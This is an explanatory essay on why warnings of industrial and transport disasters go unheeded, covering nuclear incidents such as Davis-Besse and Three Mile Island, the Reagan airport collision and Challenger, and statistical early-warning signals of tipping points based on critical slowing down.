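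In October 2011 the members unanimously approved reforms, described in World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. WANO would review plants more often, review each company's head office too, and prepare for accidents as well as try to prevent them. It planned to increase its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400, according to Dalrymple. It also began giving each chief executive a confidential numerical rating after a review. In 2017 Prozesky hoped that chief executives would discuss these ratings with each other, which suggests that WANO's ratings did not yet create the peer pressure that INPO's did.

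WANO later announced that it had finished all 12 of its reform projects. World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements* gives Prozesky's figure of about 6,000 safety improvements at members' plants. The figure measures effort, not risk reduction, since one flood barrier could reduce risk more than a hundred changes to procedures. WANO's reviewers now take a plant's design into account, but according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO still did not evaluate the design itself.

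The basic arrangement has not changed. WANO's members met in Tokyo in September 2026, with Tokyo Electric Power among the hosts. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reports that WANO still operates with strict confidentiality, and that it and its members use AI to monitor and analyze performance.

### Confidential reports to a neutral body

Two American programs collect reports through an agency that neither belongs to the industry nor regulates it. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except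 in cases of accidents or crimes, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs a similar program for offshore oil and gas, called SafeOCS. Federal law restricts the bureau to using the reports for statistics, so the offshore regulator can't use them to punish a company. Near-miss reports are voluntary, but operators must report certain equipment failures. The program is better suited to finding patterns than to giving urgent warnings. The bureau's *Precursor Safety Data Publications* page includes reports from as late as January 2026, but it lists annual offshore reports only up to 2023.

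Both programs offer the people who report problems more protection than INPO does, and both publish findings that anyone can read. But NASA can only alert the FAA or an airline to a hazard, and once it has removed the names from a report, it can't go back to check whether anyone fixed the problem. INPO knows which plant had the fault and sends a team back to check whether it was fixed.

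## Why precursors that were seen were not acted on

In each case below, people noticed the danger, recorded it and told an organization that could have reduced it but didn't act in time.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, the Babcock & Wilcox reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9% of full power when a false signal cut the supply of feedwater to one of its steam generators. With less water to carry heat away, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. According to the NRC's summary of the event, the relief valve on the pressurizer opened nine times in rapid succession and then stuck open.

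Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the pressure fell. High-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, began to replace the lost water. But the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut back the injection.

The water level in the pressurizer was misleading because the system was boiling. Water under high pressure stays liquid far above its normal boiling point, but when the pressure drops, some of it turns to steam. The steam bubbles push water into the pressurizer, so the level can rise while the reactor is losing water. Operators of these plants had learned to fear the opposite problem, a system completely full of water, which they called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam in the pressurizer, pressure is hard to control and can damage equipment.

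About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the operators shut a second valve, the block valve, which stopped the leak. The event did no serious harm.

### Where the warnings stopped

Several people understood what had nearly happened:

| Who | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Kelly, Babcock & Wilcox engineer | November 1977: tell operators when they may stop the injection | The one colleague who replied thought the operators had acted correctly, given their training |
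| An NRC official | January 1978: operators could make the same mistake elsewhere | The NRC did not notify the utilities |
| Bert Dunn, Kelly's colleague and an expert on emergency cooling | February 1978: a stronger memo with specific instructions | Two departments never settled a technical objection |
| Carlyle Michelson, Tennessee Valley Authority engineer | April 1978: a report to Babcock & Wilcox on a rising level with falling pressure | The company took nine months to answer and told no customers |
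| James Creswell, NRC inspector | Months of questions about Davis-Besse | Creswell reached two NRC commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident |

Dunn's memo was the most specific. It proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection only if the low-pressure pumps had taken over and the flow had been stable for about ten minutes, or if both pressure and temperature had returned to normal. Neither condition included the level in the pressurizer. Although the outcome had been harmless, Dunn warned that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

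Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox rejected the new instructions. The customer service department reasonably worried that they might make a system go solid, meaning fill completely with water, and in August 1978 one of its managers asked another department to resolve the question. It was still open in March 1979. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also received Michelson's analysis, with no better result.

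In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded these warnings. It is easy to be too harsh in hindsight, since engineers write many memos about dangers that never materialize, but acting on this warning would have required very little. The commission estimated that the accident cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion. If writing and sending a letter to every customer had cost $10,000, it would have been worth doing even if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion accident by only 1 in 100,000.

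### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, feedwater pumps stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The relief valve opened, the reactor shut down, and the valve then failed to close. Two minutes into the accident, the injection pumps began supplying about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and within a few minutes cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

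| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| First fault | A false signal reduces feedwater | Feedwater pumps stop |
| Relief valve | Sticks open | Sticks open |
| Operators' response to the rising level | Cut back injection | Cut back injection |
| Time until the block valve closed | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the fuel | None | Failed cladding on about 90% of fuel rods |

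The higher power and the longer delay both made the accident worse. More than a third of the cooling system's water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that if the operators had left the injection running, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

The plant's owner had responded to an earlier precursor, but its response made the accident harder to recognize. After the relief valve at the same reactor stuck open in March 1978, the company installed an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. When the light went out on the morning of the accident, the operators assumed that the valve was shut.

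Dunn's instructions might have prevented the accident if they had reached the operators. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the reports could take months to reach the training department. That department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. A direct instruction from the reactor's maker would probably have had more effect than another such report.

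Later events support Dunn, because crews could handle the fault once they knew what it looked like. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River, also a Babcock & Wilcox plant, and about 70% of one group of instruments failed or became unreliable. According to the NRC, the operator correctly decided he had too little information to justify stopping the injection. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was unharmed. When the relief valve at Davis-Besse itself failed to close properly in June 1985, operators shut the block valve.

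### Why a ranking would have missed it

The ASP program came too late to help. Minarick and Kukielka date its start to June 15, 1979, eleven weeks after the accident. Even then, analysts gave the 1977 event a score of only $10^{-3}$. The failure of both emergency feedwater pumps at Davis-Besse, found during a test in December 1977, scored $3 \times 10^{-2}$, 30 times higher. A sticking part had disabled one pump, and blown fuses had disabled the other.

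A manager who worked down the list by score would therefore have dealt with the pumps first. The pumps deserved attention, since losing all emergency feedwater is dangerous. Three Mile Island also happened to lose its emergency feedwater for eight minutes, because two valves were closed, but investigators concluded that this had no significant effect on the outcome. The lower-ranked problem was decisive. Operators cut back cooling because they trusted the wrong gauge.

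A calculation from 1980 shows how hard that problem was to score. A congressman had asked how likely the events at Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco would have seemed beforehand. Three fellows of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards first tried the event trees of the Reactor Safety Study, and got meaningless results because the trees left out important features of Babcock & Wilcox plants. They then built their own tree:

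- Feedwater problems occur 3 times per reactor-year, and each time the relief valve has a 0.03 chance of sticking open.
- In half of all cases the relief valve is in use. In the other half, operators have already blocked it.
- The crew wrongly cuts back injection with probability 0.027.
- The crew then fails to close the block valve in time with probability 0.125.

For an accident like Three Mile Island, the result is

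$$3 \times 0.03 \times 0.5 \times 0.027 \times 0.125 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-4}$$

per reactor-year. The two figures for human error assume that three people in the control room make mistakes independently, so that $0.3^3 = 0.027$ and $0.5^3 = 0.125$. But all three had the same training and were looking at the same gauge. The fellows themselves noted that the written procedure called for cutting the injection when the level was high. If the three people always make the same mistake together, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.5, and the result is about $7 \times 10^{-3}$, some 45 times higher. Representatives of Électricité de France, the French utility, reported an even larger effect. They calculated a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the accident at first, and up to $6 \times 10^{-3}$ when operators' errors linked the events.

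The fellows' figures also imply that once a crew had cut the injection with the valve open, it had a 1 in 8 chance of failing to close the block valve in time, or 1 in 2 if errors are shared. Both are far above the 1 in 1,000 score. These numbers are rough, and the fellows chose them after the accident. The lower score may have been reasonable for Davis-Besse itself, where the reactor was producing little heat and the crew did find the leak, but it was a poor guide to the danger at similar plants running at full power.

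In 1983, Basin and colleagues suggested that every plant review all 529 reports that had passed the program's first screening, because an event that was minor at one plant could be serious at another. This is less work than it sounds, since many of the reports would not apply to a given plant. Such a review would have alerted every utility with the same type of reactor to the 1977 event.

Before using a score to set priorities, someone should also ask whether the crew made things worse while following its training, and how many other crews have the same training. In the 1977 event the crew did make things worse this way, and every crew at a Babcock & Wilcox plant had the same training.

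### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

Twenty-five years later, Davis-Besse produced another famous precursor. The top of a reactor vessel, called the head, is a thick steel dome. The rods that control the chain reaction pass through holes in the dome, each lined with a metal nozzle. In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. Such a crack can eventually break a nozzle off and open a large leak. That August, the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting.

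FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay the inspection until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff prepared an order that would have barred the plant from running past December 31, 2001 without an inspection. According to NIRS, an American antinuclear group, the agency's head of reactor regulation and its executive director had both signed the order before the NRC abandoned it. Under a compromise, FirstEnergy moved the refueling forward by six weeks, and the reactor ran until February 16, 2002.

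Inspectors then found cracks in several nozzles, three of which had leaked. While repairing one in March, workers discovered a cavity about the size of a football beside it. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, and the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of the head, down to a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining was now holding the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do.

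Warning signs had appeared for years. Boric acid deposits had built up on the head, and by the 2000 refueling rust had stained them red. Boric acid also coated the containment building's air coolers, and rust particles clogged the radiation monitor filters, which staff had to replace far more often than usual. Staff mostly treated these signs as separate maintenance problems.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy said its staff expected nozzles to crack eventually but thought other plants would see the problem first, because Davis-Besse was relatively new. The NRC replied that the company had behaved as if cracking was impossible, not just unlikely. The company's reasoning was weak, because other plants had already seen the problem by late 2001.

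Three investigations examined the NRC's part. The NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force reported in September 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that both the NRC and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found that NRC staff had let the plant keep running largely because they were concerned about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The Inspector General added that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, when the proper test was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety.

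The commissioners rejected this. The NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) released a point-by-point rebuttal and a letter in which the chairman, Richard Meserve, called the report largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticized the decision. Its *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, and that staff had adapted guidance meant for reviewing license changes requested by utilities.

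FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly staff had inspected and cleaned the reactor head, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over the false statements. This partly excuses the NRC, but it also shows the danger of relying on a company to describe the risk of a delay that benefits it.

In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an official says the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. That is surely true, but the only way to find the hole was to shut the plant and look. A regulator that waits for this kind of evidence before ordering an inspection will usually get it too late.

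The NRC later scored the condition of the plant at $6 \times 10^{-3}$. The score accounts for the cavity, debris that could have blocked the supply of recirculated cooling water, and high-pressure pumps that might have failed when pumping that water. The plant would have needed both the water supply and the pumps if the lining had burst. No one had considered these faults together beforehand, and a plant that looked acceptable in late 2001 turned out to have one of the highest-scoring precursors since the 1980s.

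### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, searched existing records for earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. It published the results that March in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport*.

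| October 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Commercial flights arriving or departing | 944,179 |
| Encounters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |

The wider category comes to about 13 encounters a day, and the closer one to about two a month. Most of the 15,214 were probably unremarkable, because helicopters routinely flew near the airport and controllers often let the helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. The 85 closer encounters are more worrying, but the count is hard to interpret without figures from comparable airports.

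The layout of the routes was stronger evidence. Helicopters could fly along the east bank of the Potomac River at up to 200 feet, underneath the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height might pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach path. Small errors by either pilot could eliminate that margin. Anyone with the charts could have worked this out without any near misses, though the encounters confirmed that aircraft did come close.

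The FAA, which sets the routes, already had the data but restricted helicopter traffic near the airport only after the collision. In January 2026, the NTSB blamed the accident partly on the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and act on the information it had. Babcock & Wilcox had one clear memo to answer, whereas the FAA had reports of close encounters scattered over three years, and no set number of them required a review of the route. At the average rate of two a month, a rule requiring a review after the tenth close encounter would probably have triggered one within about five months.

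### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss shows both that a dangerous sequence of events can begin and that this time it stopped. People tend to give the second fact too much weight.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. In one experiment, participants read about a manager who made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, although the decisions were the same. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose to drive on more often than those who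 did not, because the risk felt smaller to them, even though both groups had the same information about the odds.

Near misses that end safely justify some reassurance, but much less than people usually take from them. Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants without destroying a core. If each event had had a 28% chance of ending in core damage, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all nine unharmed. The nine events are decent evidence against a risk much above 1 in 4, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

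The experiments involved hypothetical missions with nothing at stake, so they can't show how large the effect is in a working organization. Airline records are more informative. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that safety improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found something similar in experiments on hurricanes. People who heard that a storm had missed a house became more complacent, but details of how nearly it had caused a disaster counteracted this. How an event is written up therefore matters. A busy manager reading about Davis-Besse in 1977 is likely to worry if the report says "at full power the core would probably have been uncovered", but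 not if it says only "Operators closed the valve after 20 minutes".

Organizations can also get used to a fault gradually. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) used interviews and NASA's records to study the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier flights, beginning with the shuttle program's second, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time, engineers analyzed the damage, found a reason to accept it and flew again, and they came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, it happened even though the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules.

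On the evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because of the cold. Their chart of earlier damage left out the temperatures of flights without damage. The complete record was much more alarming. All four flights below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.4%. The 65°F dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, so the real evidence is a little weaker.

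Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers that night. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a launch review normally required proof that it was safe. There was little data on cold flights, so whichever side had to provide the proof was likely to lose.

One well-documented disaster can't show how often organizations normalize a fault without harm. But the same pattern appears at Davis-Besse, where staff got used to boric acid, and at Three Mile Island, where operators had seen high temperatures in the pipe below the relief valve for weeks, so they paid little attention to them during the accident.

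### What a response rule needs

Better judgment would have helped in all these cases, but it is hard to guarantee in advance. A *response rule* is a decision, made before any warning arrives, about who must do what when it does. The cases suggest four things that it should specify. The rules in the last column are invented examples:

| Element | What went wrong without it | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
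| Owner | Two departments at Babcock & Wilcox each left Dunn's question to the other | One named engineer decides whether to warn customers |
| Deadline | Michelson waited nine months for an answer | The engineer decides within 30 days |
| Preset trigger | The FAA had records of 85 close encounters but no number that required a review | Ten close encounters in a year start a review of the route |
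| Burden of proof | The NRC seemed to want proof that Davis-Besse was unsafe | A plant with known risk factors must inspect or shut down by a fixed date |

A deadline needs a default action that takes effect if the owner doesn't decide, because otherwise missing the deadline has the same result as rejecting the warning. For Dunn's memo, the default could have been to send customers provisional instructions to keep the injection running. Customer service could still have raised its objection about going solid, but the delay would have left operators with too much water instead of too little.

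One credible warning is enough to justify a small response, such as sending a letter, but a rule that shut down a reactor after every boric acid deposit would quickly lose support. One intermediate response is to clean the reactor head and photograph the metal underneath at the next scheduled outage. At Davis-Besse, this might have revealed the corrosion years earlier without an extra shutdown.

Requiring operators to prove that their plants are safe also has a drawback, because some plants will shut down for inspections that find nothing. The case for the requirement is strongest when an inspection can settle the question and an accident would be severe, as with the cracked nozzles. The case is much weaker when no available test could prove safety, because operators could then never meet the requirement.

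Even a rule with a clear trigger can fail if no one enforces it. A written procedure at Three Mile Island required operators to close the block valve if the pipe below the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks before the accident, but operators had come to regard the high reading as normal, and the block valve was still open. Closing it would have isolated the relief valve before it stuck. The plant also had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes.

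## Detecting an approaching tipping point from slower recovery

Some systems produce no faults or near misses before they change, so a response rule needs another trigger. A shallow lake can look almost as clear as ever until shortly before it turns turbid. Before its clarity visibly declines, the lake may start to recover more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm that stirs up nutrients. Scientists call this slowing near a tipping point *critical slowing down*.

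### A ball in a flattening valley

A system that can tip is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a low hill on one side and a long drop beyond it. The air is so thick that the ball gains no momentum, so its speed depends only on the steepness of the slope. Small random pushes keep moving the ball off the bottom, and each time it rolls back. In a lake, the ball's position is the amount of algae, the pushes are changes in the weather, and the long drop leads to the turbid state.

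Suppose phosphorus slowly builds up in the lake, making the valley shallower and the hill lower. The ball rolls back more slowly on the gentler slopes. New pushes arrive before it has recovered from earlier ones, so it strays further from the bottom and stays close to where it was a moment ago. If we measure its position regularly, we will find a higher variance and a higher *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each measurement and the one before. At the tipping point, the hilltop and the valley bottom merge, and the ball rolls away.

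### The mathematics of slowing down

The simplest equation with this kind of threshold is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - x^2$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, $t$ is time, and $r$ measures how far the driver, such as phosphorus, still is from the threshold. The state stays constant when $x^2 = r$, so at $x = \sqrt{r}$ and $x = -\sqrt{r}$. The upper value is the valley bottom, because if $x$ rises slightly above it, $x^2$ exceeds $r$ and $x$ falls back. The lower value is the hilltop. The two meet when $r$ reaches 0, and when $r$ is negative, $x$ falls whatever its value. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

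To find the recovery rate, let $y$ be a small deviation from the valley bottom, so that $x = \sqrt{r} + y$. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r - (\sqrt{r} + y)^2 = -2\sqrt{r}\,y - y^2$$

When $y$ is small, $y^2$ is negligible. What remains is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda y, \qquad \lambda = 2\sqrt{r}$$

A deviation therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, and $\lambda$ is the recovery rate. It falls to zero at the threshold.

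Random pushes add a noise term:

$$dy = -\lambda y\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $dW$ is the random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. Over a short time $dt$, the noise adds $\sigma^2 dt$ to the variance of $y$, while recovery removes $2\lambda\,dt$ times the current variance. These balance when

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

If $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements, a deviation shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$ from one measurement to the next. The noise that arrives in between has nothing to do with the earlier deviation, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is

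$$\rho_1 = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

This table gives the results for $\sigma^2 = 0.0002$ and $\Delta t = 1$:

| $r$ | Recovery rate $\lambda$ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation $\rho_1$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.0005 |

The variance rises tenfold, but it has only doubled by the time $r$ has covered three-quarters of the distance to the threshold.

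The formulas also show why it helps to measure both indicators. If the weather becomes stormier and $\sigma^2$ doubles, the variance doubles too, although the lake is no closer to its threshold. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so it stays the same.

### Where the idea came from

According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, physicists first described critical slowing down in magnets, and Wissel extended it in 1984 to systems such as animal populations. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that the same signals could appear in lakes, climates, brains and financial markets, because systems near a threshold behave alike even when their details differ. The most direct test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery, but this is impractical for most natural systems. Researchers can instead measure variance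 and autocorrelation as the system responds to natural disturbances.

In 2008 Vasilis Dakos, Scheffer and four co-authors found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the start of Antarctic glaciation about 34 million years ago. Every record they chose ended in an abrupt change, so the study could not measure how often the signal gives false alarms. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which announced the study with Wageningen University, cautioned that the method could not easily show whether today's climate as a whole is near a tipping point, because human influence is changing the climate too fast to leave long enough records.

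### What the formulas assume

Researchers often leave the method's assumptions unstated. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set them out explicitly. In terms of the example, they are roughly these:

- One driver moves the system slowly and steadily toward the threshold. The derivation treated $r$ as constant while a disturbance died away.
- The noise is small, and its strength stays the same. Otherwise $y^2$ is not negligible, or the variance changes for reasons unrelated to recovery.
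- The system stays close to a stable equilibrium, and that equilibrium is the one about to disappear.
- Measurements are numerous, and frequent enough to catch a disturbance before it has died away.

Noise that is small far from the threshold can become large near it, because the hill shrinks. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give a formula for the average time until noise alone pushes the system over:

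$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{r}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,r^{3/2}}{3\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the worked example this is about 19 million time units at $r = 0.01$ but only about 5,000 at $r = 0.005$. A system whose driver moves slowly will therefore probably tip somewhat before $r$ reaches 0. If the assumptions fail more badly, a system can tip with no earlier slowing of recovery, or its recovery can slow even though it doesn't tip.

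### Choosing what to measure, and how often

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes a standard procedure and applies it to a simulated population that collapsed after about 970 time steps of steadily heavier harvesting.

An analyst must first choose a variable that fluctuates in the direction the valley is flattening, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. As the model approaches the threshold, temperature and salinity in one northern region fluctuate more and more, but they rise and fall together. Warmth makes water lighter and salt makes it heavier, so their effects on density nearly cancel. The strength of the currents depends on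 density, so its variance hardly rises until the threshold is very close. The sum of temperature and salinity, in suitable units, gives a strong signal much earlier.

A poorly chosen indicator is hard to notice because it can stay flat whether or not the system is safe. If related variables disagree, that is one clue that the indicator is a poor choice. The best protection is some understanding of which feedback is likely to drive the collapse.

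The time between measurements should be shorter than the recovery time. With measurements only every 5 time units, the autocorrelation in the worked example would stay below 0.01 until $r$ had fallen past 0.25, and would reach only 0.37 at $r = 0.01$. Autocorrelation near zero throughout a record is therefore a sign of slow sampling. Dakos and his co-authors point out that many monitoring programs have this problem because they deliberately space their samples to avoid autocorrelation. Very frequent sampling has a milder drawback. With measurements every 0.01 time units, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, and a small measurement error can hide the change.

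### Removing the trend and sliding a window

A steady trend or a seasonal cycle spreads the data out and makes neighboring values more alike, even if recovery has not slowed. Analysts therefore draw a smooth curve through the record and study only the deviations from it. A curve that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in the deviations, while one that is too flexible follows the fluctuations and removes the signal. When Dakos and colleagues used very flexible curves, the standard deviation sometimes appeared to fall even though the population was heading for collapse.

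The analyst then computes the variance and autocorrelation within a window that slides along the record. The window is commonly half as long as the record, which is 485 points for the simulated population. Longer windows give steadier estimates but blur recent changes. With 50 measurements, the worked example's autocorrelation is 0.14 at $r = 1$, with a standard error of about 0.14, and 0.37 at $r = 0.25$, with a standard error of about 0.13. This rise is only slightly larger than the combined uncertainty of 0.19 and could easily be chance, but the later rise to 0.82 would be obvious.

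Slow systems may leave little time between the first detectable signal and the collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated a 110-year approach to a threshold, with parameters estimated from Atlantic sea temperatures. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance became detectable about 47 years before the threshold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at the same point needed a window of about 75 years, so variance was the better indicator. In roughly the last 16 years before the threshold, the average wait for a random collapse was shorter than the 50-year window, so the system could easily have tipped before anyone could collect a full window of data.

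Windows with too few data can reverse an indicator's apparent trend. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, a 30-day window left just ten observations, and the indicators often appeared to fall over time. Repeating the analysis with several windows and smoothing curves helps expose this problem, but an analyst who reports only the combination with the strongest trend will overstate the evidence.

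### Testing whether the rise is real

Kendall's tau measures how consistently an indicator rises. It compares every pair of values and counts the pairs in which the later value is higher ($C$) and those in which it is lower ($D$). For $n$ values,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If the autocorrelation in four successive windows is 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, the later value is higher in five of the six possible pairs and lower in one, so tau is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1. Tau uses only the order of the values, so a single extreme value has little influence, and a rise does not have to follow a straight line to give a high tau.

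A high tau is weak evidence on its own, because neighboring windows share almost all their data. A record of 970 points contains only two non-overlapping windows of 485. This overlap makes the indicator drift smoothly, often upwards by chance. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, demonstrated this with 400 simulated records of a population that was not approaching any threshold. A tau that was higher than 90% of the results when windows were 5% as long as the record was higher than only 60% when they were half as long.

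Analysts can allow for this by simulating many series that resemble the real record but have no approaching transition, and checking how often these produce an equally strong trend. Dakos and his co-authors generated 1,000 such series. The rise in autocorrelation in their simulated population had a tau of 0.94, which would occur by chance at most once in a thousand times. The rise in standard deviation had a p-value of 0.073, which misses the usual 5% threshold even though the population was about to collapse. This test protects against drift but not against every false alarm, because the result depends on how the analyst simulates a system without a transition.

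Chen and colleagues recommend a faster alternative, a modified Mann–Kendall test, which estimates the effect of overlapping windows from the record itself. They also found that too few data can hide an approaching tipping point. When they cut records of 20,000 measurements to 200, the values of tau spread almost evenly around zero even though harvesting was increasing. The test was demanding because the harvest rate stayed below half its critical value.

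### From a rising indicator to a date

A significant trend shows that recovery is probably slowing, but not when the system will tip. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction unless the prediction has a time limit. If a lake has not tipped ten years after a warning, the warning could have been false or merely early.

The equation can be used to estimate the date of the tipping point. Since $\lambda = 2\sqrt{r}$, the square of the recovery rate is $4r$, which falls linearly if $r$ does. Suppose $\lambda$ falls from 2 to 1 over 75 years. Its square falls from 4 to 1, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in year 100. A straight line through the values of $\lambda$ itself would reach zero in year 150, which is 50 years too late.

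This works only if the real system follows the simple equation over the whole record, which is unlikely far from the threshold. Lohmann shows that the method dates the tipping point too early in a standard model with two stable states and too late in a sea-ice model. An estimated date is therefore much less reliable than the trend it comes from.

### Flickering between states

Strong noise can push a system into a different state and back several times before the final change. A lake might turn turbid for a summer and then clear. Researchers call this *flickering*, and detecting it requires different indicators. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, with stronger noise, the standard deviation rose for about 8,000 of the 10,000 time steps and then fell, because by then the population spent most of its time in the collapsed state. This fall would have made the danger appear to recede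 while the collapse was becoming permanent.

A better approach is to test whether the data come from one state or two. One method fits a separate model on each side of a dividing value and checks whether the two together fit the data better than a single model. Another reconstructs the shape of the valley from how often the system visits each value. Unlike slowing down, flickering is strong evidence that a second state exists, but it comes late, because the system has already crossed over at least once.

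### Comparing many places at once

Long records are rare, but a single satellite image can show thousands of patches of vegetation. Neighboring patches influence each other, for example when seeds spread between them. Near a threshold, each patch recovers slowly, so differences between areas last longer and have time to spread to neighbors. Variance across the landscape and correlation between neighboring patches should then rise, much as they do over time in a single record.

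Drylands also have more specific signals. Scheffer and colleagues describe models in which vegetation forms a maze-like pattern as the climate dries, then breaks up into spots shortly before it disappears. But Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes caution that several patterns can be stable under the same conditions, so spots alone don't prove that collapse is near. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* tested spatial indicators on networks of connected units and found that some fell rather than rising as the tipping point approached.

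### Training a classifier on simulated collapses

Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognize an approaching transition since 2021, when Thomas Bury and colleagues published a deep-learning method. Real collapses are too rare to train on, so the networks learn from large numbers of simulated time series with known outcomes. They can use patterns that variance and autocorrelation don't capture, and can estimate what kind of transition is coming. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) describes EWSNet, a network that learned from simple theoretical models and then predicted real transitions in climate records and animal populations.

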